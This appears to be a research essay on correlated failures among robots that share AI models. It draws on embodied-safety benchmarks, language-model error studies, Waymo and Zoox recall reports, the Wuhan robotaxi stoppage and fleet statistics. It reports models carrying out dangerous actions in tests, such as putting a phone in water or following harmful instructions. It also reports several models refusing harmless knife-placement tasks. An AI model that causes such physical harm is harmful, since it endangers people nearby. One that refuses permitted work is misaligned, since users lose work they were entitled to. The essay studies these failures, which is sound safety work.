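Suppose the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks and the model misjudges it 80% of the time. When it does, one arm puts the kettle within the toddler's reach in 90% of cases. A weaker arm, which often can't lift a full kettle, puts it there in only 30%. The stronger arm therefore does harm 7.2 times per 100,000 tasks and the weaker arm 2.4 times. The rates differ because the arms differ, but the model's misjudgment causes the harm in both cases. If retraining cut the model's error rate from 80% to 8%, both arms would do a tenth of the harm with no change to their hardware.

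The weaker arm also makes accidents coincide less often. Suppose two robots face the situation at once, and the model always misjudges 80% of such scenes and never misjudges the other 20%. The correlation between their accidents is 0.64 if both robots have strong arms, but 0.23 if one has a weak arm. Both robots receive the same decision from the model, but the weak arm often fails to lift the kettle, so a wrong decision doesn't always lead to an accident.

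Some errors of understanding depend on the body even more. In one example from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, the robot's instructions limit each arm to 10 kg and require both arms for anything heavier. If a model didn't follow this rule and lifted a 15 kg box with one arm, the robot might drop it, while a robot with stronger arms would lift it safely. Similarly, if a model moves an open cup of milk over a laptop, a steadier arm is less likely to spill it, and an arm of a different length may take a path that misses the laptop.

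### The same dangers, given to several models

If models from different companies miss the same dangers, buying a different model won't make robots' failures independent. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *LEASH*. They gave five general-purpose models the same 13 tasks on a real Dobot arm, using safe props such as silicone knives and an unpowered phone. Each model controlled the arm through software tools, without any special safety instructions, and tried each task once. The researchers counted a run as harmful if the robot did something dangerous, such as carrying a cup of milk directly over a phone, even if it damaged nothing.

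The table shows the number of harmful runs, worked out from the rates they report for each type of task.

| Danger | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting electronics in water, or a lit candle in a box of paper | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Carrying milk over a phone or power strip | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving a blade near a person's hand | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
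| A hand entering the basket where the robot is about to put a blade | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A note in the scene that orders something dangerous | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving food after the user has mentioned an allergy to it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All five models failed at least one of the milk tasks, and none completed either task safely. If each model's harmful runs had fallen at random among the 13 tasks, this would happen about 2% of the time. But any of the six groups could have stood out by chance, so the result is only suggestive. A larger set of simulated tasks showed a similar pattern. Astra, Sol and Argon all did worst on tasks where the request was harmless but the obvious way to carry it out was harmful, causing harm in 32%, 52% and 22% of those runs, respectively.

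The models differed much more when the request itself was dangerous. Opus and Sol put the phone in the water, while Astra and Argon did not. Two robots running different models might therefore not both have that accident, though they would probably both have the one with the milk. Grok did badly almost everywhere, but Zhu and colleagues attribute part of its harm to unstable movement, so its results are weaker evidence about understanding.

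Other benchmarks also suggest that models have trouble with the same types of danger. All the older models tested in *PASTABench* (2026) did worst on risks that come from failing to act. *GuardianBench* (2026) took the hazards that 16 models had wrongly judged safe and sorted them by type of error. The same type was the largest for every model, at 58% to 87% of its misses, though the models may have missed different hazards.

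*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* gives one example of several models missing the same danger. Three leading 2025 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all chose an unsafe place to grip the same pictured object with a simple clamp. The researchers picked that example out of 164, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Overall scores, like the success rates of different arms, can't show whether models share the same failures. On *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises a risk and responds properly, the best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of decisions about single scenes fully right, but other models may have failed on different scenes. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether a planning model enforces safety rules, monitors its surroundings and asks people for clarification. Publishing each model's result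 on every item would let researchers measure the overlap directly.

### One model, asked more than once

Simulated tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that robots sharing a checkpoint don't share every misjudgement. They gave each model 29 dangerous instructions, such as putting a lighter in a child's lunchbox, three times each. Astra went ahead in 10 of its 87 runs, Sol in 13 and Argon in 2. None of these numbers is divisible by three, so each model must have responded inconsistently to at least one instruction. Argon can't have gone ahead all three times with any instruction.

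Astra's ten harmful runs could have come from ten instructions that it followed once each, or from three that it followed every time and a fourth that it followed once. In the first case, judging by these runs, two robots running Astra would never both follow the same instruction. In the second, they would both follow it about 10% of the time. If errors occurred at random, the figure would be 1.3%. The published averages don't distinguish these cases. Reporting results for each task along with the number of repetitions, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes, would be enough to tell them apart.

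The same model can also judge a danger differently in a new setting. In simulation, Astra safely moved a knife or another hazardous object around someone's forearm in 16 of 18 runs. On the real robot arm, with a mannequin's hand in the way, it refused to start. Sol, Opus and Argon refused too, and all four refused to place a small knife near the hand. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, all four started at once. The robot and its cameras had not changed, so the refusals seem to come from how the models respond to the sight of a person. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules caused the refusals.

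This partly supports the sceptic, because two robots with the same model may reach different decisions if their surroundings look different. But it also shows that robots can fail together by refusing the same tasks. Four models from three companies all declined two tasks that a person might reasonably want done.

Sol followed 15% of the dangerous instructions in simulation and all three of those given on the real arm. In the simulated phone task, the instruction mentioned the water, but on the real arm Sol was told only to put the phone in the bowl and had to notice the liquid itself. Sol may not have seen the liquid, which would make this an error of perception rather than judgement.

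### How often language models share errors

Researchers have measured shared errors much more thoroughly in language models than in robots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 71 models, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

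This figure measures how similar the models' mistakes are, not how often two models are wrong together. If a robot's model only has to decide whether an action is safe, it can be wrong in just one way, so two models that misjudge the same scene always give the same answer. Their agreement on errors would be 100% even if they rarely failed on the same scene.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint failure. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them at random. But some applicants were presumably unsuitable, and accurate models would all have rejected them, so the gap overstates how often the models made the same mistake.

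Using different models gives no protection when all of them fail on the same problem. In Chen's tests, 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. Chen also found that the format of the questions mattered. When graduate-level science questions came without answer options, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. Questions without options are closer to a robot's situation, since a robot isn't given four possible plans with one guaranteed to be safe.

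Choosing models that work differently may help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well each pair's answers compressed together, because a compression program can use one text to shorten another that shares many of its patterns. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum possible. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for those with the fewest.

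The relationship was fairly weak (a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning), but its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in what the answers meant did not help predict shared errors, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. A robot maker could therefore choose two models that give quite different answers in conversation and still find that they fail together.

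The maker may not know which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

These percentages are useful for comparing remedies, but they can't serve as accident rates for robots, which spend most of their time on easy tasks and don't all face the same ones. The results suggest that switching some robots to another company's model would reduce the semantic errors they share with the rest, but wouldn't remove the errors common to all the models. Robots that run the same checkpoint should usually share at least as many errors as robots that run different companies' models, apart from the variation between runs that Astra and Sol showed.

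### Whether each maker's training separates the errors

Robot makers often train a shared model further on their own data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports the main early experiments on whether this makes failures more independent. The experiments compared how often several models all failed the same person with how often they would have if their failures were independent. Models trained on the same records, for example to predict people's employment and income, usually shared more failures than models trained on separate records from the same source.

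Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The detectors shared more failures when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they adjusted all its parameters. The same was true of a language model. But detectors trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs shared the most failures. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that CLIP's broader training had kept the other detectors from learning the quirks of one photograph collection.

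A method that changed less than 0.1% of the language model's parameters left about as many shared failures as one that changed them all, so a maker can't judge how separate its model has become by counting the parameters it changed.

These results suggest that thorough retraining by each maker might stop robots from sharing errors that they would still share after light retraining. But Bommasani and colleagues trained their models on the same judgements that they later tested. A robot maker usually trains on gripping, folding and carrying, with few examples of a child reaching for a knife. That training probably does little to change how the model judges danger.

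*HazardArena* (2026) tested this more directly, using pairs of closely matched scenes in which the same kind of action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. After further training on safe tasks only, several VLAs became better at those tasks but also carried out more of the dangerous ones. The same trend appeared on a real Franka arm. In the kettle example, this would mean a robot that is more likely to complete the act but no better at judging whether it should. Two makers who separately train the same model on harmless data could therefore both make its shared flaw more dangerous.

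A model can also keep its old errors when it gains a new ability. Kim and colleagues compared a text-only model with a related Meta model that also accepts images. When both answered a written question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Robot models also seem to inherit much of their ability to recognize danger from the general-purpose models they are built on. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's robot reasoning model scored about the same on physical-safety questions as its parent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its further training had included examples of such questions. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that this later model did significantly better than its own parent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on tests of physical safety and complied about as well with rules on harmful content. Two models with similar scores may still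 make different errors, but the scores give no evidence that they do. Because Google did the further training itself, every robot maker that uses the model gets both its improvements and its remaining weaknesses.

### What is left when chance slips disappear

If the opposing argument is right, shared errors will eventually make up most of the remaining failures. Retries, further training, and better hands and controllers could all lead to this by removing random mistakes.

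Suppose a robot fails on 10% of attempts because of chance slips, such as a cup turning in its grip. Its AI model also misjudges 0.5% of tasks and repeats the same mistake on every attempt. With one attempt per task, the robot fails about 10.5% of the time, and misjudgements cause only 5% of the failures. If the robot can try up to three times and always notices a slip, slips cause only 0.1% of tasks to fail. The total failure rate falls to about 0.6%, and misjudgements cause 83% of the failures.

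Retries don't correct the misjudgements. A robot that puts a kettle in front of a toddler has carried out its plan, so it has no reason to try again, and a second attempt would put the kettle in the same place. In practice, retries would remove fewer slips than in this example, because robots don't detect all their failures, as Cui and colleagues' verifier showed.

Training has a similar effect if it improves movement faster than judgement. But developers can also train a model to make fewer misjudgements. If they cut the rate in the example from 0.5% to 0.05%, the robot would fail on 0.15% of tasks, and misjudgements would cause only a third of those failures. Shared errors will cause most failures only if they prove harder to remove than slips.

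Recent progress suggests that some errors of understanding are not especially hard to remove. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark of household tasks on which AI agents rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, Astra avoided harm on 89% of dangerous instructions and Argon on 98%. The tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Models have improved less on dangers the instruction doesn't mention, such as the phone under the path of the milk.

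A small correction may reduce even those errors. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, the researchers trained a robot reasoning model on 200 images paired with rules about the robot's limits. It then broke such rules less often than any of the major models they had tested. Zhu and colleagues gave their models a written safety policy, without retraining them, and added a second model to check each task and action. With these safeguards, Astra, Sol, Opus and Argon succeeded in all eight of their runs with the milk, after completing none of them safely before.

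The best argument against worrying about shared errors of understanding is that one correction can protect every robot that runs the model. If each robot made its own separate misjudgements, engineers would have to find and fix them one by one.

The reply has limits. One of the 13 rules in the policy forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry. The milk result therefore shows that models can follow a rule about a danger someone has already identified, but it is weak evidence of how they handle dangers nobody has listed. Written rules may also work better for some models than others. In *CAPSafe* (2026), examples of safe plans consistently helped models complete tasks safely, but general safety guidelines helped only the proprietary models. *HazardArena* trained VLAs to refuse dangerous tasks and found that they tended to respond to superficial patterns in the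 scene. It also tested a separate model as a safety check, but that model had its own blind spots.

How quickly a correction spreads depends on how robot makers obtain the model. Google supplies Gemini Robotics ER 2 as an online service, so it can offer a corrected version to every maker at once. A maker that has downloaded an open model and trained it further would have to apply the correction to its own version and validate the robot again. Some robots could therefore continue to make the same misjudgement long after others had been corrected.

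## Different sites and the events that reach many of them

A robot that would set a hot kettle beside a toddler can only do so when it is carrying a hot kettle and a toddler is at the table. According to the sceptic's third premise, such situations arise at different sites on different days, so robots that share a flaw still fail one at a time. This holds only if the difficult situations at one site are unrelated to those at another, as in the example of the two kitchens.

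### Most triggers are local

Most triggers come from a site's layout, objects and people. For example, a pallet left across an aisle blocks the robots in only one warehouse, and a child reaching for a knife affects the robot in only one kitchen. Jayaraj's "site drift" also happens at a different rate in each factory, since one line's fixtures may be worn while another's are new.

Even robots in the same building can have different problems. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, summarises a newsletter's report on six humanoid robots that AGIBOT put to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished the shift. One couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store, and another couldn't stock shelves. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether all six ran the same model, so it is only an anecdote. It still fits the sceptic's view,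 because only one robot left the store after failing to get around the bin.

Other events reach many sites. The table sorts some examples roughly by reach, with approximate durations.

| Event | What it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A bin in the way, or a knife near a child | One robot or one room | Minutes |
| Smoke from a burning building | One street | Hours |
| Roadworks | Every vehicle that uses the road | One night to several months |
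| A power cut | A district or a city | Hours to days |
| A storm or flood | A city or a region | Hours to days |
| A holiday | A whole country | A day or more, every year |
| New packaging on a popular product | Every site that stocks it | Months or years |
| A lost connection to the operator's computers | Every robot that needs the connection | Minutes to hours |
| A software update | Every robot that installs it | Until the next update |

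An event that reaches many sites doesn't always reach them on the same day. A power cut affects a whole district at once, but new packaging reaches each shop only as the old stock sells out, so the failures it causes may be weeks apart. Holidays bring candles, costumes and crowded kitchens to millions of homes at once, but developers know the dates and can test for these conditions in advance.

Forecasts give similar warning of bad weather. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, paused its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2025 because of a flash-flood warning. A pause like this prevents accidents that might have happened together, but it also interrupts service for every customer at once.

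Unlike the other events, a software update changes the robot rather than its surroundings. An update that crashes on installation stops every robot immediately. If an update instead makes robots misjudge a rare situation, every robot gains the same defect, but the defect can cause a failure only when a robot meets that situation.

A few wide-reaching events are enough to make failures far from independent, even when most failures have local triggers. Suppose two robots each fail on one day in 1,000. Local triggers cause 95% of each robot's failures, and the other 5% come from events that make both robots fail. They then fail together about once in 20,000 days, which is about 50 times as often as the once in a million days expected if their failures were independent.

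### Flaws that whole robotaxi fleets shared

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are the best-documented test of the third premise. Their operators report safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and the reports are public. All of an operator's cars run the same driving system, which combines trained models, rules and maps. One system can control thousands of cars in several cities, although these systems aren't robot foundation models.

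On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and injured no one. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. The vehicles used two generations of its driving system, which have different sets of sensors.

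Different sensors didn't protect either generation, because the car detected the water but made a mistake in deciding what to do about it. That is closer to a semantic error than a perceptual one. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank, so a trained model may have made the choice or an engineer may have written a poor rule. The 100% figure is a judgement about the cars' shared software, because the report describes only one car that failed, so at most one of the two generations had shown the fault on the road.

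Three other recalls also covered every vehicle running the affected software. The table counts only events the operators described in their reports, and the last column measures time from the first of these events.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | Time until every vehicle had a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations and one earlier event | 56 days |
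| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | 1 | Same day, through limits on where and when cars drove |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks (July 2026) | 3,871 | 13 | 79 days |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July 2026) | 105 | 1 | 25 days |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's school-bus defect began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

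This was a semantic error in the driving system, since the car had seen the bus but misjudged what to do. It arose when a new prediction method interacted with an older feature that had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo had installed the release across most of the fleet by mid-September, but the 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November, an average of about one every four days. None of the cars hit anyone. The defect mattered only when a car met a school bus, so the cars did not fail simultaneously even though they shared it.

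The last citations came while Waymo was still installing the correction, which it released in stages from 5 to 17 November. Releasing updates gradually, as Hammond and colleagues recommend, limits the damage from a bad update, but when the update is a correction, it also leaves some vehicles with the old flaw for longer.

At least one Waymo car passed a school bus for a reason other than this defect. On 12 January 2026, after the correction, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, also notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The immediate error was human, but someone who only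 counted violations would have attributed it to the model.

The Zoox recall involved a perceptual error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox car that drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed it off with cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with remote guidance. Zoox concluded that its software might not detect heavy smoke, and found no other such event in its records.

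The smoke in this case came from one fire, but smoke from a wildfire can cover a whole district. The same weakness could then affect many cars on the same afternoon. A single accident is therefore poor evidence that the failures a flaw causes will always be local.

More than one company's self-driving cars seem to have trouble at emergency scenes. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US auto safety official had warned self-driving companies the week before about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. The warning doesn't show that different companies' cars fail on the same occasions.

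Discovering a shared defect can also take many vehicles out of service at once. After an incident in April 2025, Zoox resumed operations in all its service areas only after confirming that every affected vehicle on public roads had new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Such a pause inconveniences taxi passengers, but hospitals with the same delivery robots could all lose the use of them because of a flaw found at one hospital.

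### Seven cars in one day

Of these cases, Waymo's roadworks recall, which Madhok cites, is the clearest example of several cars making similar driving errors on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way.

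Chance alone is a poor explanation for seven events on one day. Even if such events were independent and averaged one a day across the fleet, which is far more than the 13 dated events suggest, seven or more would fall on the same day only about once in 33 years.

Waymo gave two explanations for the May events, and one or both may apply. The system may have failed to recognise the roadworks, a perceptual error, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, a semantic error. Either would be a mistake by the driving system, and Waymo did not mention remote staff or lost connections in its explanation.

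The roadworks were presumably the common trigger, though the seven cars may not all have entered at the same place. A closed lane and a glass shelf are both local hazards, but hundreds of robotaxis may drive past the lane in an evening, while a shelf in a private kitchen affects one robot. The third premise is therefore stronger for a robot that works alone than for robots that share a site. A warehouse with 200 mobile robots is more like the freeway, because all of them can encounter the same badly placed pallet within an hour.

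Waymo's first correction didn't prevent the second group of events. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures, but the cars then failed in a different way in another region. After 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it changed the driving software itself. The new version is better at recognising roadworks, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in them. A correction sent to every vehicle helps only to the extent that it covers the triggers the vehicles meet next.

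### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for an answer.

This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, an average of almost two per vehicle.

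More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to collect or move the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo cautions that congestion or other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of the 1,593 stops.

The city counted the effects differently. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. The agency believes its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

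The driving system handled most of the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, over four for every recorded stop. The main problem was a cautious rule that sent Waymo's remote assistants more questions than they could handle. Waymo had introduced the rule early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a later city hearing that the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Connection problems may also have contributed, since a Waymo spokesperson quoted by Lightsource said the power cut's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations.

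A queue for help can make robots stop together. Suppose 800 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once in every 25 minutes of driving, 32 requests arrive each minute and almost no car waits. Now suppose dark traffic signals make each car ask once in every ten minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer. Stopped cars therefore build up until only half the fleet is moving at any time, and each request takes about ten minutes to answer. Each car needs help two and a half times as often while driving, but the share of cars at a standstill rises from almost none to half.

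Each car's wait depends on how many others asked for help before it, even if they made different mistakes at different signals. A shared support desk can therefore link robots at otherwise unrelated sites. It could also link robots from different makers, if the makers hired the same company to assist their robots remotely.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region should shorten the queue, but it also gives every car there another shared input, so a wrong mark could affect all of them.

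### The stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that the police said there were no injuries and blamed a "system failure", the cause of which they were still investigating. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars.

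The most specific explanation so far comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 100 days after the stoppage. It attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety procedure that made each car stop where it was. The article names no source for this, so the cause isn't established, and the stoppage can't count as evidence of errors in the driving model.

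If the explanation is right, each car did what its designers had intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping together on main roads block traffic and put passengers in danger. The same article describes a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard that would require a driving system to keep control through its on-board system when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails. A car that can reach the side of the road on its own would still stop when the others did, but it would be less likely to cause a collision.

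### From robotaxis to other robots

A sceptic can reasonably point to the two largest stoppages. The main causes in San Francisco were a cautious rule and a shortage of remote staff, and the cause in Wuhan was apparently a lost connection. Driving-system errors led to the four recalls, but most of the events in them happened one at a time. Only the roadworks recall involved both driving-system errors and clear clusters on particular days, and its largest cluster was seven cars out of thousands.

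Robotaxis of one operator are also more alike than robots from many makers. They share a driving system, maps, remote staff and often the same roads. A thousand robots from 20 makers might share only an AI model. They would install updates on different dates, follow different rules when a connection fails and use different support desks, so a single event would probably stop fewer of them at once. But if all the makers use the model as an online service, as with Gemini Robotics ER 2, an outage could affect every robot that depends on it.

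Shared defects, however, could take longer to find and fix when many businesses own the robots. Waymo owns all its cars and can see all their records, so it could restrict the whole fleet on the day one car drove into a flood. If 500 businesses had owned those 3,791 vehicles, one of them would have had an odd accident that the other 499 might never have heard about. Flaws in a model that many robot makers share could therefore last much longer than the 25 to 79 days that three of the recalls took.

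These cases can't show how often wide-reaching events make robots fail together, because operators file recall reports only when something goes wrong. A storm that a thousand robotaxis drive through safely produces no report. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to count the storms, power cuts and updates that reached a fleet, including those that caused no trouble. Indoor robots would also face a different mix of events, with flooded roads mattering less than holidays and new packaging.

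Researchers could test the third premise directly by running one checkpoint at many sites on the same days and recording the date and trigger of every failure. They would then compare pairs of robots at the same site with pairs at different sites. If robots at different sites failed on the same day no more often than chance predicts, while robots at the same site did so more often, the sceptic would be right about local triggers.

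Such a trial would have to run long enough to include some events that reach many sites. A few weeks of ordinary work, with no storm, holiday or update, would favour the sceptic even if the sceptic were wrong. Researchers could avoid a long wait by causing some of the events themselves, for instance by delivering the same new packaging to every site on one morning or installing an update everywhere at once.

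## Small fleets now, large ones later

A trial at many sites would need many robots. The sceptic is right, in the fourth premise, that most operators have only a few today, but fleets are growing quickly.

### How many robots there are

Factories had a record five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

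Counts of humanoids vary much more, partly because trackers disagree about what a humanoid is. In its first count, the federation found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). That count includes robots without legs but leaves out consumer and military robots. For the same year, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), and the research firm IDC counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

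The trackers do agree that shipments are growing fast. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global's figure of about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. For the same period, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites nearly 25,000 from IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and the Chinese count that Garlick cites is higher still. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to reach half a million by 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

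The July 2026 recalls list robotaxis by the driving software they ran, and give a minimum of 3,871 cars for Waymo and 105 for Zoox. The humanoid counts are sorted by maker or use, not by AI model, so we can't tell from them how many robots share a model.

The five million industrial robots are a poor guide to that number. More than three-quarters of them were in place before OpenVLA came out in 2024, and most industrial robots still repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one job. Humanoids are a better starting point. IDC's two figures add up to about 43,000 humanoids shipped between January 2025 and June 2026. If one in ten (an invented share) ran the same model or a derivative of it, about 4,300 robots would share that model, slightly more than the number of cars in Waymo's July recall. The same share of the shipments forecast for 2030 would add 50,000 to 120,000 robots that year.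 Any robot arms running the model would add to these totals.

### One company's robots and everyone else's

Susanne Bieller, the federation's general secretary, told Reuters that carmakers are testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers". These fleets are small, but if 300 companies each ran 12 robots on the same model, 3,600 robots would share it.

A shared defect affects all 3,600 robots, and pooled records would reveal it much sooner. If the defect doubled each robot's failure rate from once in 1,000 days, one company would need about a year of records to notice, while someone with all the records would notice within a week.

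An ambulance service cares about how many robots in its city one event can affect, and an insurer cares about how many of the robots it covers can be affected, regardless of who operates them.

### How a weak correlation grows

The number of robots also determines how much a correlation matters. Let n be the number of robots, p each robot's chance of failing on a given day, and ρ the correlation between any two robots' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent.

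The variance of the number of failures measures how far that number tends to stray from its average. It is the sum of each robot's own variance plus the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted in both orders. Each robot's variance is p(1 − p), and there are n of them. Each pair's covariance is ρp(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Adding these gives

variance = n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

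The part before the bracket is the variance if the robots failed independently, and the bracket is the factor by which correlation multiplies it. Inside the bracket, the 1 accounts for a robot's own failures and (n − 1)ρ for its correlation with the n − 1 others. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, so 100 times as many robots form about 10,000 times as many pairs.

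In the table, p and ρ are both 0.001. At this correlation, if one robot fails, another's chance of failing that day is about 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The last two columns give the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is roughly how far the number of failures in a day tends to be from the average.

| Robots | Average failures a day | Bracket | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.001 |
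|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 32 | 1,000 |

An operator would almost certainly not detect this correlation in a pilot with 100 robots. For independent robots, an estimate of the bracket from a year of daily records would typically fall between 0.93 and 1.07 by chance, so a true value of 1.1 would be easy to miss. With 10,000 robots, the correlation accounts for ten-elevenths of the variance.

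If failures are independent, the standard deviation falls from about a third of the average with 10,000 robots to 3% with a million. With the correlation, it stays about as large as the average no matter how many robots there are.

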